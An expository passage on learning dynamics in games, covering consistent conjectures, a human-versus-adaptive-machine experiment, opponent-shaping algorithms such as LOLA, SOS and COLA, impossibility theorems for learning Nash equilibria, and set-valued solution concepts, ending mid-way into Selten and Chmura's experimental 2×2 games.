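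In the duopoly, a firm that conjectures a slope of λ actually responds with a slope of −1/(2 + λ). If both firms start at 0 and repeatedly correct their conjectures, the conjectures become −1/2, −2/3, −3/4 and so on, approaching −1, the only consistent value. Each correction makes the conjectures more accurate but lowers both firms' profits. At −1, total output is 1/2, the price equals the cost, and neither firm makes a profit.

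The tandem game has no consistent pair of linear conjectures. If a rider conjectures that the other responds with any slope other than −1, its own response has a slope of exactly −1. But if the other rider correctly conjectures that slope of −1, it wants to push harder without limit.

Calderone and colleagues note that even quadratic games may have no consistent conjectures. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) adds that duopolies with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjectures of any polynomial form. When quadratic games do have consistent conjectures, repeatedly correcting the players' conjectures usually leads to only one of the possible pairs. If the consistent slopes are complex numbers, the players' real-valued conjectures keep oscillating.

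### People against adaptive machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested these concepts on people. In each of three online experiments, 20 participants moved a cursor to choose a number h and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which also depended on a hidden number m chosen by a machine. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. The costs were

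c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm.

To find the consistent conjectures, let L be the change in m that the human expects per unit of h, and K the change in h that the machine expects per unit of m. Setting each player's total derivative to zero gives the slopes of their actual responses, which must equal the other player's conjecture:

K = (7L − 5)/(5L − 15) and L = (1 − 2K)/(1 − K).

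Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2L² + L − 5 = 0, so L is about 1.35 or −1.85. If the machine starts from K = 0 and keeps correcting its conjecture, L goes through 1, 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30 towards 1.35, with the error roughly halving each time. The other solution is unstable.

| Equilibrium | h and m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
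| Stackelberg, human leading | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy instead of an action, much like a player in Howard's metagames. Here the machine commits to m = 5h/11. The human's best choice is then h = 0, which gives the machine its lowest possible cost.

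In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent at seven different rates. At rate 0 it stayed at its Nash action, and people's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate it matched h almost at once, and people moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with themselves as leaders. The bar showed them the cost of each choice after the machine had responded, so they didn't need a model of the machine. People who followed the slope of their own cost with m held fixed would have ended at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine learned.

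In the second experiment, the machine played m = Lh in one trial and the same policy plus a small constant in the next. It used the difference in people's choices to estimate K, then updated L. Over ten rounds, play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards consistent conjectures. The shift was statistically significant for the policies but not for the actions. The shift left the people better off and the machine worse off, because the machine optimised against its estimate of K without accounting for how a new policy would change people's choices.

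In the third experiment, the machine accounted for that effect. It tried two slightly different values of L, compared its costs, and moved L in the better direction. People's choices shifted to the machine's optimum, although they were still choosing well given its policy. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, but its final L differed significantly from 5/11.

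The shifts are good evidence that the machine's learning rule can determine the outcome. Chasnov and colleagues found similar shifts with other starting policies, other machine optima and non-quadratic costs. The evidence that play reached the exact equilibria is weaker, because with 20 people a test can easily miss a small difference. The Nash result also involved a machine that never adapted, so it shows only that people responded well to a constant action.

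Only the machine in the third experiment chose its policy for its effect on the other player. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about policies too. The machine could then reason one level higher, and so on indefinitely, though the researchers saw no sign of this in the experiments.

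## Opponent shaping and the demand for mutually consistent learning rules

LOLA, an early shaping method, assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other. Some researchers have responded by weakening the shaping near the points where naive learners would stop updating. Others have tried to make the players' models of each other accurate.

### The LOLA update

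Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and their losses are L1 and L2. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) have player 1 expect one naive step from player 2:

Δy = −α ∂L2/∂y.

Here α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that player 1 attributes to player 2. Player 1 then tries to lower L1(x, y + Δy), its loss after that step. If the step is small, this loss is approximately

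L1 − α (∂L1/∂y)(∂L2/∂y).

Player 1 descends the slope of this expression in x. With b = ∂²L1/∂x∂y and c = ∂²L2/∂x∂y, the product rule gives

∂L1/∂x − αb ∂L2/∂y − αc ∂L1/∂y.

| Term | What it measures | Value at a stable fixed point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∂L1/∂x | Player 1's naive slope | Zero |
| −αb ∂L2/∂y | How player 2's expected step changes that slope | Zero, because player 2 would not move |
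| −αc ∂L1/∂y | How changing x would redirect player 2's step, and what that is worth to player 1 | Often not zero |

The last term is the shaping term. It depends on ∂L1/∂y, the slope of player 1's loss in player 2's parameter. At a stable fixed point, each player's loss has zero slope in that player's own parameter, so ∂L1/∂y must also be zero if the two losses are identical or exactly opposed. In other games it usually isn't zero, so LOLA learners move away from the point.

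Foerster and colleagues dropped the middle term to concentrate on shaping. Letcher and colleagues restored it, and the calculations below include it.

The shaping term also makes cooperation possible. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each player learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA learners with −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. A player that rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives a naive opponent a reason to cooperate more after its next update, and the shaping term pushes LOLA learners toward policies with this effect.

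### Pushing too hard on the tandem

In the tandem game, where the losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, shaping hurts both riders. Here b and c are both 2, so each LOLA rider's slope is

2(x + y) − 2 − 2α[2(x + y) − 2] − 4α(x + y).

This is zero when

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

For α = 0.1, the total force is 4/3. If the riders push equally, each has a loss of (4/3)² − 4/3, or about 0.44, while naive riders who push equally end with a loss of 0. When α is 1/4 or more, the LOLA riders' forces grow without limit from almost every starting point.

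Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. Each rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off. With α = 0.1, even after both forces have stopped changing, each rider still expects the other to reduce its force by about 0.07 at the next step.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. Setting p to 1 gives LOLA. Setting it to 0 gives LookAhead, an older method that anticipates the other player's step but doesn't try to influence it. SOS recalculates p at every step as the smaller of two values:

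- The first is small enough to stop the shaping term from turning the players' joint step against the one LookAhead would take.
- The second is normally 1, but once the simultaneous gradient is short, it equals the square of the gradient's length. Shaping therefore fades out near a critical point.

If α is small enough, the first rule ensures that SOS can converge only to critical points. The second gives SOS the local convergence guarantee mentioned earlier and lets it avoid strict saddles almost surely. In 300 runs of the tandem game at α = 0.1, SOS had an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. SOS also matched LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it mostly played tit-for-tat.

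Two SOS players still treat each other as naive learners. At a critical point, their predictions are correct only because a naive learner wouldn't move away from it either.

SOS's restraint also lets opponents exploit it. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, paired an SOS rider with a rider using LOLA without the small-step approximation. At α = 0.1, this LOLA rider pushes harder whenever the total force is below about 1.31, while the SOS rider eases off whenever it is above 1. Between those values, the LOLA rider gains at the SOS rider's expense. Two SOS riders do better than two LOLA riders, but each designer does better by choosing LOLA, whatever the other chooses. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a pair of SOS riders is not a Nash equilibrium in learning rules.

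### The consistency equations

The other approach is to correct the players' models of each other. A second-order LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner, a third-order learner assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied the limit of this sequence. Letcher had earlier suggested that LOLA failed to preserve stable fixed points because its model of the opponent was false.

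Let f1(x, y) and f2(x, y) be the steps that the two players take from the point (x, y). These update functions are consistent if, at every point,

f1(x, y) = −α ∂/∂x [L1(x, y + f2(x, y))]

f2(x, y) = −α ∂/∂y [L2(x + f1(x, y), y)].

Each player thus descends the loss it will have after the other's actual step, and takes into account how that step depends on its own parameter. The players have to be right about each other's responses everywhere, not just near the equilibrium as in a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Willi and colleagues proved that if the higher orders of LOLA and their derivatives converge, the limit satisfies both equations.

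The consistency equations still rest on one false assumption. When player 1 differentiates f2, it treats player 2 as able to see a change in x before taking its own step, but both players step at the same time. Letcher and colleagues had made the same objection to LOLA.

The higher orders don't always converge. In the tandem game with α = 1, each rider's step at order n is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y),

where order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. At a stable fixed point, where x + y = 1, the steps for orders 0 to 3 are 0, 4, 12 and 28. In Howard's two-player metagames, by contrast, two levels of anticipation produce every stable outcome. The tandem sequence does converge if α is below 3/8.

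Willi and colleagues' algorithm, COLA (Consistent LOLA), trains two neural networks to represent f1 and f2 without using the sequence. The training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation at randomly sampled points.

### What consistency changes

The tandem game with α = 1 has at least two consistent solutions. In each, both riders take the same step:

f = −2(x + y + 1) or f = −(x + y − 2)/2.

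Riders using the first rule stay put only if x + y = −1, and from any other total they overshoot that value by more with each step. Riders using the second reach x + y = 2 in a single step, where each has a loss of 2 if they push equally. Neither rule leaves the riders at a stable fixed point, which would require x + y = 1. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that learning preserves a game's stable fixed points, and it doesn't always determine what the players will do. In practice, though, separate COLA training runs found similar solutions.

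The second rule has a counterpart for every positive α, which brings the riders to rest at x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2. For α = 0.1, the rest points compare as follows:

| Riders | Total force x + y | Loss of each, if they push equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Consistent | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Minimising their total loss | 0.5 | −0.25 |

At this look-ahead rate, correcting the riders' models removes about half the harm. The rest comes from shaping itself, because each rider still pushes harder to make the other ease off.

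Consistency works much better in the game with losses xy and −xy, which Willi and colleagues call the Hamiltonian game. The consistency equations have exactly one linear solution, and it converges to the origin from every starting point at any look-ahead rate α. With α = 1, each step cuts the distance from the origin by about half, and convergence is faster with larger α. LOLA and SOS diverge when α is above 1. The origin is the game's stable fixed point, so consistent players preserve it here.

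### Three dilemmas

Willi and colleagues also compared the methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100, and the Ultimatum game. In Ultimatum, a proposer divides $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and a responder who rejects the 8–2 split leaves both with nothing. At high look-ahead rates, the results were:

| Game | LOLA | SOS | COLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
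| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Near-optimal total payoff, with a noisier form of tit-for-tat |
| Ultimatum | No reliable fair split | No reliable fair split | Fair split |
| Chicken | Crash, or swerve without the small-step approximation | Crash | Swerve |

At low look-ahead rates, every method defected in the prisoner's dilemma and reached the unfair split in Ultimatum. The prisoner's dilemma result is also weaker evidence about consistency than the other results, because COLA's networks only roughly satisfied the equations in that game.

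Hutter's analysis of Ultimatum shows that SOS can lose LOLA's ability to push for a fair split. A naive responder always moves towards accepting 8–2, since $2 is better than nothing. But if it accepts with a probability below 5/8, the proposer does better by offering 5–5. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate can therefore learn to reject more often. An SOS responder can't, because with only one parameter its step must have the same sign as LookAhead's, which is towards accepting. A 5–5 split doesn't increase the total payoff, so preferring it is a judgement about fairness.

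SOS's crash in Chicken has a related cause. When both drivers are going straight, a naive learner would start to swerve. With a high look-ahead rate, LookAhead predicts that the other driver will swerve, so it may keep going straight. SOS checks its step against LookAhead's, so it can also keep going straight. Its convergence guarantees don't prevent this because they hold only for small α.

### Correct models and preserved rest points

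Competitive gradient descent, developed by Schäfer and Anandkumar, lets players predict each other's steps correctly while preserving every critical point. Each player's step is a best response to the other's actual step in a simplified local version of the game. Schäfer and Anandkumar thought that their method was the limit of higher-order LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that it is the limit of higher-order LookAhead, so it involves no shaping. Two players using it defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

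A more accurate model of the opponent doesn't always improve a learner's payoff. Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with three kinds of opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff was −1.54 for a naive opponent, −1.04 for another LOLA learner, and −1.17 for a second-order learner. Only the second-order learner modelled its opponent correctly, yet it did worse than the LOLA learner. A pair of LOLA learners therefore passes the Nash test for learning rules when the only alternatives are naive and second-order learning. This evidence is limited because it covers three rules in one game.

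Researchers disagree about which criterion a good outcome should meet. Letcher and colleagues defend stable fixed points as the closest equivalent in games to the local minima that a single learner looks for. They also object that LOLA can push players away from such a point and leave them all worse off. This objection to LOLA is strong in the tandem game, but it doesn't show that the game's stable fixed points are good outcomes, because both riders would gain if both pushed less.

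*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets learners leave the stable fixed points for this reason. Each learner adds a multiple of the other player's loss to its own and adjusts that multiple as it learns. Two such riders end near x + y = 0.5, with a loss of about −0.25 each. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and a LOLA rider can exploit a rider that uses the method.

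Later shaping methods avoid the regress without solving the consistency equations. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) models the opponent's choice of actions instead of its learning step. It assumes the opponent is more likely to take actions with higher expected returns, and the learner shapes those returns. Agents trained with LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, but the assumption is not guaranteed to hold when the opponent is also a LOQA learner.

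*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this further. The learner becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the opponent if past play has gone better than expected for the learner, and less likely if it has gone worse. This also produces play close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues state that their method preserves Nash equilibria, because the extra term in the update is zero there. But permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the guarantee applies equally to both.

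## Why no learning dynamic finds Nash equilibrium in every game, and what it finds instead

An update rule that preserves Nash equilibria will stay at one if it gets there, but it may never reach one. Letcher's counterexample doesn't show how serious this problem is, because the game has no equilibrium to find. Every finite game has one if players can randomise, but several theorems show that broad classes of learning dynamics cannot find the equilibria of every finite game. Some researchers have therefore proposed replacing equilibria as the solution concept with the sets of outcomes that learning does reach.

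### Players who know only their own payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) traced the failure to missing information about other players' payoffs. In their model, the players' current mixed strategies determine how each strategy changes. A dynamic is uncoupled if each player's change depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Naive gradient learning and fictitious play are uncoupled.

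Without this restriction the problem is trivial, because the players could compute an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But to compute it they would need to know all the payoffs.

The proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 0 for matching and 1 for differing, except that player i gets aᵢ if it differs by playing heads. In Jordan's game every aᵢ is 1, and the only equilibrium is for all three to play heads half the time. Hart and Mas-Colell also considered games where the aᵢ are slightly different from 1. Their argument runs as follows:

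1. Player 1's payoffs don't involve a₃, so in an uncoupled dynamic player 1 behaves the same way whatever a₃ is.
2. If only a₃ differs from 1, then in equilibrium player 1 plays heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which makes player 3 indifferent. The others still play heads half the time. When a₃ is 1.1, for example, player 1's probability is about 0.524.
3. A dynamic that converges to the equilibrium must stand still there. Small changes in a₃ move player 1's equilibrium probability across a whole interval around 1/2. So when the others are at 1/2, player 1 must stand still everywhere in that interval.
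4. The same is true of the other two players. Near the equilibrium of Jordan's game, then, no player reacts to its own displacement, and the matrix that describes the motion has only zeros on its diagonal.
5. The eigenvalues of that matrix add up to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of convergence requires negative real parts, because displacements must die out.

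The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so a less selfish rule wouldn't help. It also needs only games very close to Jordan's.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if each player knows the current strategies and its own payoffs, it can check that it has no reason to leave a Nash equilibrium, but this information is not enough to guide the players to one in every game. It is enough in some special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the other's. It is also enough to reach correlated equilibria, as no-swap-regret learners do.

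### What memory adds

A player in this model remembers only the current strategies. With some memory and randomness, uncoupled players can search for an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that remembering two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. For example, a player can repeat its action if nobody changed action over the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, note that remembering one round is not enough in general, and that with finite memory and random experiments, players can get close to an equilibrium in every finite game.

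These rules work by trial and error, which is slow. If ten players each choose at random between two actions, they play a particular combination once in 1,024 rounds on average.

Memory can also help without randomness. In Jordan's game, suppose each player raises its probability of heads at a rate equal to half the payoff advantage of heads over tails. Small deviations from the equilibrium then spiral outwards, doubling about every 1.4 units of time. If each player also tracks how its payoffs are changing and responds to the payoffs it expects one unit of time later, small deviations spiral inwards, provided that its estimate of the trend adjusts quickly enough.

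Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call dynamics of this kind higher-order because players keep track of quantities besides their strategies. They proved that if a game is made up of pairwise interactions and has an isolated equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability, some uncoupled higher-order dynamic converges to that equilibrium from nearby. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to other finite games under a mild condition. A dynamic that works for one game also works for games with slightly different payoffs.

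But no single dynamic works in every game. The 2023 paper proves that every higher-order version of gradient play fails in Jordan's game for some rescaling of the payoffs. The forecasting rule above, for instance, no longer converges if we multiply all the payoffs by three or divide them by four. Someone still has to choose a dynamic that suits the game, which requires some knowledge of everyone's payoffs.

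Rescaling is a weak obstacle for a player that knows the size of its own payoffs. The 2026 paper avoids this weakness by using two four-player games with the same payoff matrices. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring, while in the other, the players form two separate pairs. Under the paper's conditions, both games have an equilibrium at the same mixed strategies. An odd number of column swaps turns the matrix describing motion near this equilibrium in one game into the matrix for the other, so the two determinants have opposite signs. Convergence requires a particular sign, so no dynamic can be locally stable in both games.

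These players see only a stream of payoffs. A player that knew its own payoff function could tell the two games apart, because player 1's payoff depends on player 2 in the ring and on player 4 in the pairs. So this result doesn't rule out every dynamic that is uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense.

Some equilibria are also not worth reaching. Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random with equal probability, they are in equilibrium but average 1/2 instead of the 1 they would get by coordinating. Toonsi and Shamma showed that higher-order gradient play can converge to this equilibrium only if its extra variables are internally unstable. A player with such variables may fail to learn its best action even when its payoffs never change.

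### Do learning-aware players escape?

LOLA learners use the other players' losses, so their dynamics are coupled and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover them. They still fail to find the Nash equilibrium in Jordan's game. Player 1 corrects for player 2's expected naive step, but that step depends on player 3's strategy, not player 1's. No LOLA player reacts to its own displacement from equilibrium, so the eigenvalues again add up to zero.

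With second-order LOLA, player 1 does react to its own displacement, because it expects player 2 to anticipate player 3's step, which depends on player 1's strategy. If the players' learning rates are small and their look-ahead rate is a little above 0.2, they converge to the equilibrium of Jordan's game from nearby. But when a₃ differs from 1, player 1 benefits from shifting player 2's strategy, and the players settle slightly away from the equilibrium. Knowing the other players' payoffs therefore removes the informational obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but shaping gives players a reason to leave it.

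Shapers that learn how others respond only from past play are still uncoupled, but the 2003 theorem doesn't cover them because they use memory. They also may not be looking for a Nash equilibrium of the single round. In the teaching game, Row does better by keeping Column away from that equilibrium.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues proved their impossibility theorem without assuming that players are uncoupled, so even knowing all the payoffs doesn't help a continuous dynamic without randomness or memory. The proof uses this two-player game, with the pure Nash equilibria in bold:

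| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| B | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| C | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

From (A, A) we can go to (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B), (C, A) and back to (A, A). Only one player changes action at each step, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Such a loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. Games with such ties are degenerate, and almost all games are nondegenerate.

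The space of mixed strategies has no holes, so we can imagine a rubber sheet stretched across the loop. If a dynamic brought all play to the loop, it would eventually carry the whole sheet into a thin tube around the loop, while the sheet's rim still ran once around the loop. A sheet inside the tube can't span the hole in the middle, so it would have to tear, and a continuous dynamic can't tear it.

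Players can still find an equilibrium, since they could all move straight to (A, A) from wherever they start. But then, even if the designer makes them stop at each of the other equilibria on the loop, a slight disturbance would usually send them towards (A, A). The theorem rules out a dynamic for which the whole loop is a single stable destination.

The problem remains even if we accept approximate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues calculated that, when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the strategy pairs from which neither player can gain more than 0.09 by switching strategy still form a ring. The hole in the ring closes when this limit reaches some value between 0.09 and 0.12. Small changes to the payoffs leave the ring of approximate equilibria intact, so this version of the theorem also covers nondegenerate games.

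A similar obstacle exists for gradient learners. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player controls three numbers between 0 and 1. The game's first-order Nash equilibria, which are the points where neither player can gain, to a first approximation, from any small allowed change, form a six-sided loop and one isolated point.

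No continuous, deterministic method that stops at all of these equilibria can make the whole set stable and also ensure that play converges to it from every starting point. Adding momentum or another common form of finite memory doesn't help. The problem doesn't depend on an exact coincidence, because it also arises in a range of nearby games for sets of approximate equilibria, provided the approximation is close enough. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use randomness, jump discontinuously, move along the set, or aim for one selected equilibrium.

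### Convergence that is too hard to compute

In nondegenerate games, topology no longer prevents convergence to exact equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* describes two families of dynamics that always converge in such games. In the first, all players move straight toward one chosen equilibrium. The second divides the strategy space into slices and leads play in different slices to different equilibria.

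Both are flawed in practice because someone has to know the equilibria already. The paper formalizes this objection in theorems about local tractability, which means that players can compute each step efficiently. A locally tractable dynamic may still need an enormous number of steps.

Suppose a dynamic moves straight toward a Nash equilibrium and its steps are easy to compute. A single step then gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and the paper shows how to search a line for equilibria efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, and an efficient method for it would solve every problem in that class efficiently. Such a dynamic would therefore put PPAD inside P, the class of problems with efficient solutions. Most computer scientists believe P doesn't contain all of PPAD.

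| What players could compute efficiently | What would follow |
| --- | --- |
| Each step of the straight-line dynamic | P = PPAD |
| Each step of the sliced dynamic | NP = RP |
| Each step of a convergent dynamic, and a measure that always improves until play reaches an equilibrium | PPAD = CLS |

The second consequence would mean that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The third would mean that every PPAD problem could be solved by steadily improving some measure, though perhaps very slowly. Few computer scientists expect either to be true.

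The paper's Impossibility Conjecture is that if any locally tractable dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in February 2026.

The paper also explains why a proof may be hard to find. If P and PPAD differ, a proof can't rely only on the obvious strategy of querying a supposed dynamic for its steps at various points and using the answers to locate an equilibrium. An adversary can answer with steps that the prover could have computed anyway, and then complete those answers into a dynamic that converges.

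If the conjecture is true, players in some games will either fail to converge or have to do infeasible calculations at each step. But a dynamic might still converge in most of the games people care about.

### Conley's theorem

In the 1970s, the mathematician Charles Conley defined cycling broadly enough to cover the long-run behaviour of any continuous dynamic in a bounded space, long before Letcher suggested accepting cycles as solutions.

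A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it when we allow arbitrarily small jumps. More exactly, for every ε above 0, play can get from the point back to itself in a sequence of stretches, with a jump of at most ε after each stretch. The chain recurrent set contains all such points. It splits into components, and within each component play can get from any point to any other with arbitrarily small jumps of this kind.

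Conley proved that every such dynamic has a continuous function that decreases whenever play is outside this set and is constant on each of the set's components. Play can therefore cycle forever only within the set, and play that starts anywhere else moves towards it as the function decreases.

A simple example is the replicator dynamic, the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size goes to zero. Under it, an action's probability grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. In matching pennies, if the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, so play circles the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2 without getting closer. Every pair of mixed strategies is chain recurrent, so the chain recurrent set excludes none of them.

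In the running prisoner's dilemma example, each player's probability of cooperating falls under the replicator dynamic unless it is already 0 or 1. The chain recurrent set consists of the four pure outcomes. It includes mutual cooperation because the dynamic can't raise the probability of defecting from zero. Only mutual defection attracts nearby play, so a useful prediction must include only the components that attract.

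The chain recurrent set can also change abruptly when the dynamic changes slightly. In matching pennies, adding even a tiny pull towards 1/2 to both players' probabilities makes play spiral in to the equilibrium, and the set shrinks from the whole space to that one point. Milionis and colleagues consider the set too brittle because any model of how players learn is only approximate. They prefer coarser descriptions that survive small changes to the dynamic.

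### Sink equilibria

Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta proposed a simpler set-valued concept, the sink equilibrium, in 2005. It uses a graph with a point for every combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching to its best reply. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. Later work often includes an arrow for every switch that benefits the player making it, which makes no difference when each player has two actions.

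Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because following arrows in a finite diagram must eventually lead into a set that no arrow leaves. If players take turns at random and follow the arrows, they enter a sink with probability 1 and never leave.

In matching pennies, the loser always wants to switch. The arrows run from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads) and back, so the only sink equilibrium contains all four outcomes. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step, the players spend a quarter of their time in each outcome and average the same payoff as in the Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, every arrow leads from cooperation to defection, so mutual defection is the only sink equilibrium.

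Sinks are closely related to the attracting components of the chain recurrent set. When only one player is moving between two actions, the replicator dynamic follows the arrow between them. An attracting component that contains one combination of actions must therefore contain every combination the arrows lead to. Biggar and Iman Shames proved in 2023 that each attracting component contains a sink equilibrium. They conjectured that the two match one to one. This holds in two-player zero-sum games, but Biggar and Papadimitriou later showed that it fails in some other games.

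This connection matters because the arrows are much easier to analyse than a continuous dynamic. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* proposes that the "meaning" of a game should be a map from the players' possible starting points to where the replicator dynamic takes them. It conjectures that an efficient algorithm can describe all the attractors of any game. If so, this solution concept would avoid Nash equilibrium's computational problem.

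### Cooperation depends on how we treat ties

The players in these examples choose single actions, which leaves no room for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. We can instead let them choose policies for the repeated game. With δ = 0.9, Row's average payoffs are:

| Row's policy | Column always cooperates | Column plays tit-for-tat | Column always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
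| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1.4 | 1 |

If players switch only when they strictly gain, there are two sink equilibria, mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection. But a tit-for-tat player loses nothing by switching to unconditional cooperation while its partner plays tit-for-tat. If we allow such neutral switches, Row can become an unconditional cooperator, Column can then gain by always defecting, and Row will respond by defecting too. Neither player will switch after that, so mutual defection is the only sink equilibrium.

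Chain recurrence allows the same drift, because small errors can gradually replace tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation. Once Row cooperates unconditionally with probability above 4/9, Column does better by always defecting. Mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium of this game, but learners that drift between equally good policies may not stay there.

### What the larger sets cost

Sink equilibria and chain recurrent sets always exist, and the dynamics that define them lead to them. But they can be very large. With twenty players and two actions each, a sink equilibrium may contain more than a million combinations of actions, so knowing that play will stay among them may barely help predict what any player will do.

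The prediction also depends on the dynamic. In matching pennies, every pair of strategies is chain recurrent under the replicator dynamic, but only the equilibrium is chain recurrent if both players move straight toward it. It also matters whether players move in turn or at the same time. In Bach or Stravinsky, the sink equilibria are the two outcomes where the players attend the same concert. If they start at different concerts and both switch to their best reply at the same time in every round, they never reach a sink.

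Neither concept tests whether a player would gain by changing its learning rule. In the teaching game, the only sink equilibrium is Down and Left, even though Row can do better by teaching Column to play Right.

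## Impulse balance, payoff sampling and other balance points of simple learning

A recurrent set shows which outcomes keep coming back, but not how often. To predict frequencies, some economists start from a simple rule for how people choose and look for its balance point, where players who follow the rule keep choosing each action as often as before. They call this prediction a stationary concept. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared four such concepts with Nash equilibrium in laboratory experiments.

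### Four rules

Each rule describes a large population whose members meet at random.

- **Quantal response equilibrium**, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that players make mistakes, but that costly mistakes are rarer. A player chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(λEₐ), where Eₐ is the expected payoff of a. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, choices approach best replies.
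- **Action-sampling equilibrium** assumes that each player recalls n past choices from the other side and plays the best reply to that sample.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium** comes from Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*. Each player tries each action n times and adopts the one that paid most, as someone new to a town might try each route to work. In the original version, n is 1.
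- **Impulse balance equilibrium** assumes that a player who sees that the other action would have paid more receives an impulse towards it, equal to the payoff forgone. In equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

Impulse balance gives losses double weight. A player's security level is the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee, and any payoff below it counts as a loss. Selten and Chmura implement the double weight by halving only the part of a payoff that exceeds the security level.

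The first three concepts have a balance point in every finite game, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that Nash used. Impulse balance is harder to extend beyond two actions because there are several ways to do it. In *Generalized impulse balance*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2014) proposed one for a class of games in which each player has three actions.

### One game worked through

This is the first of Selten and Chmura's experimental games:

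| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

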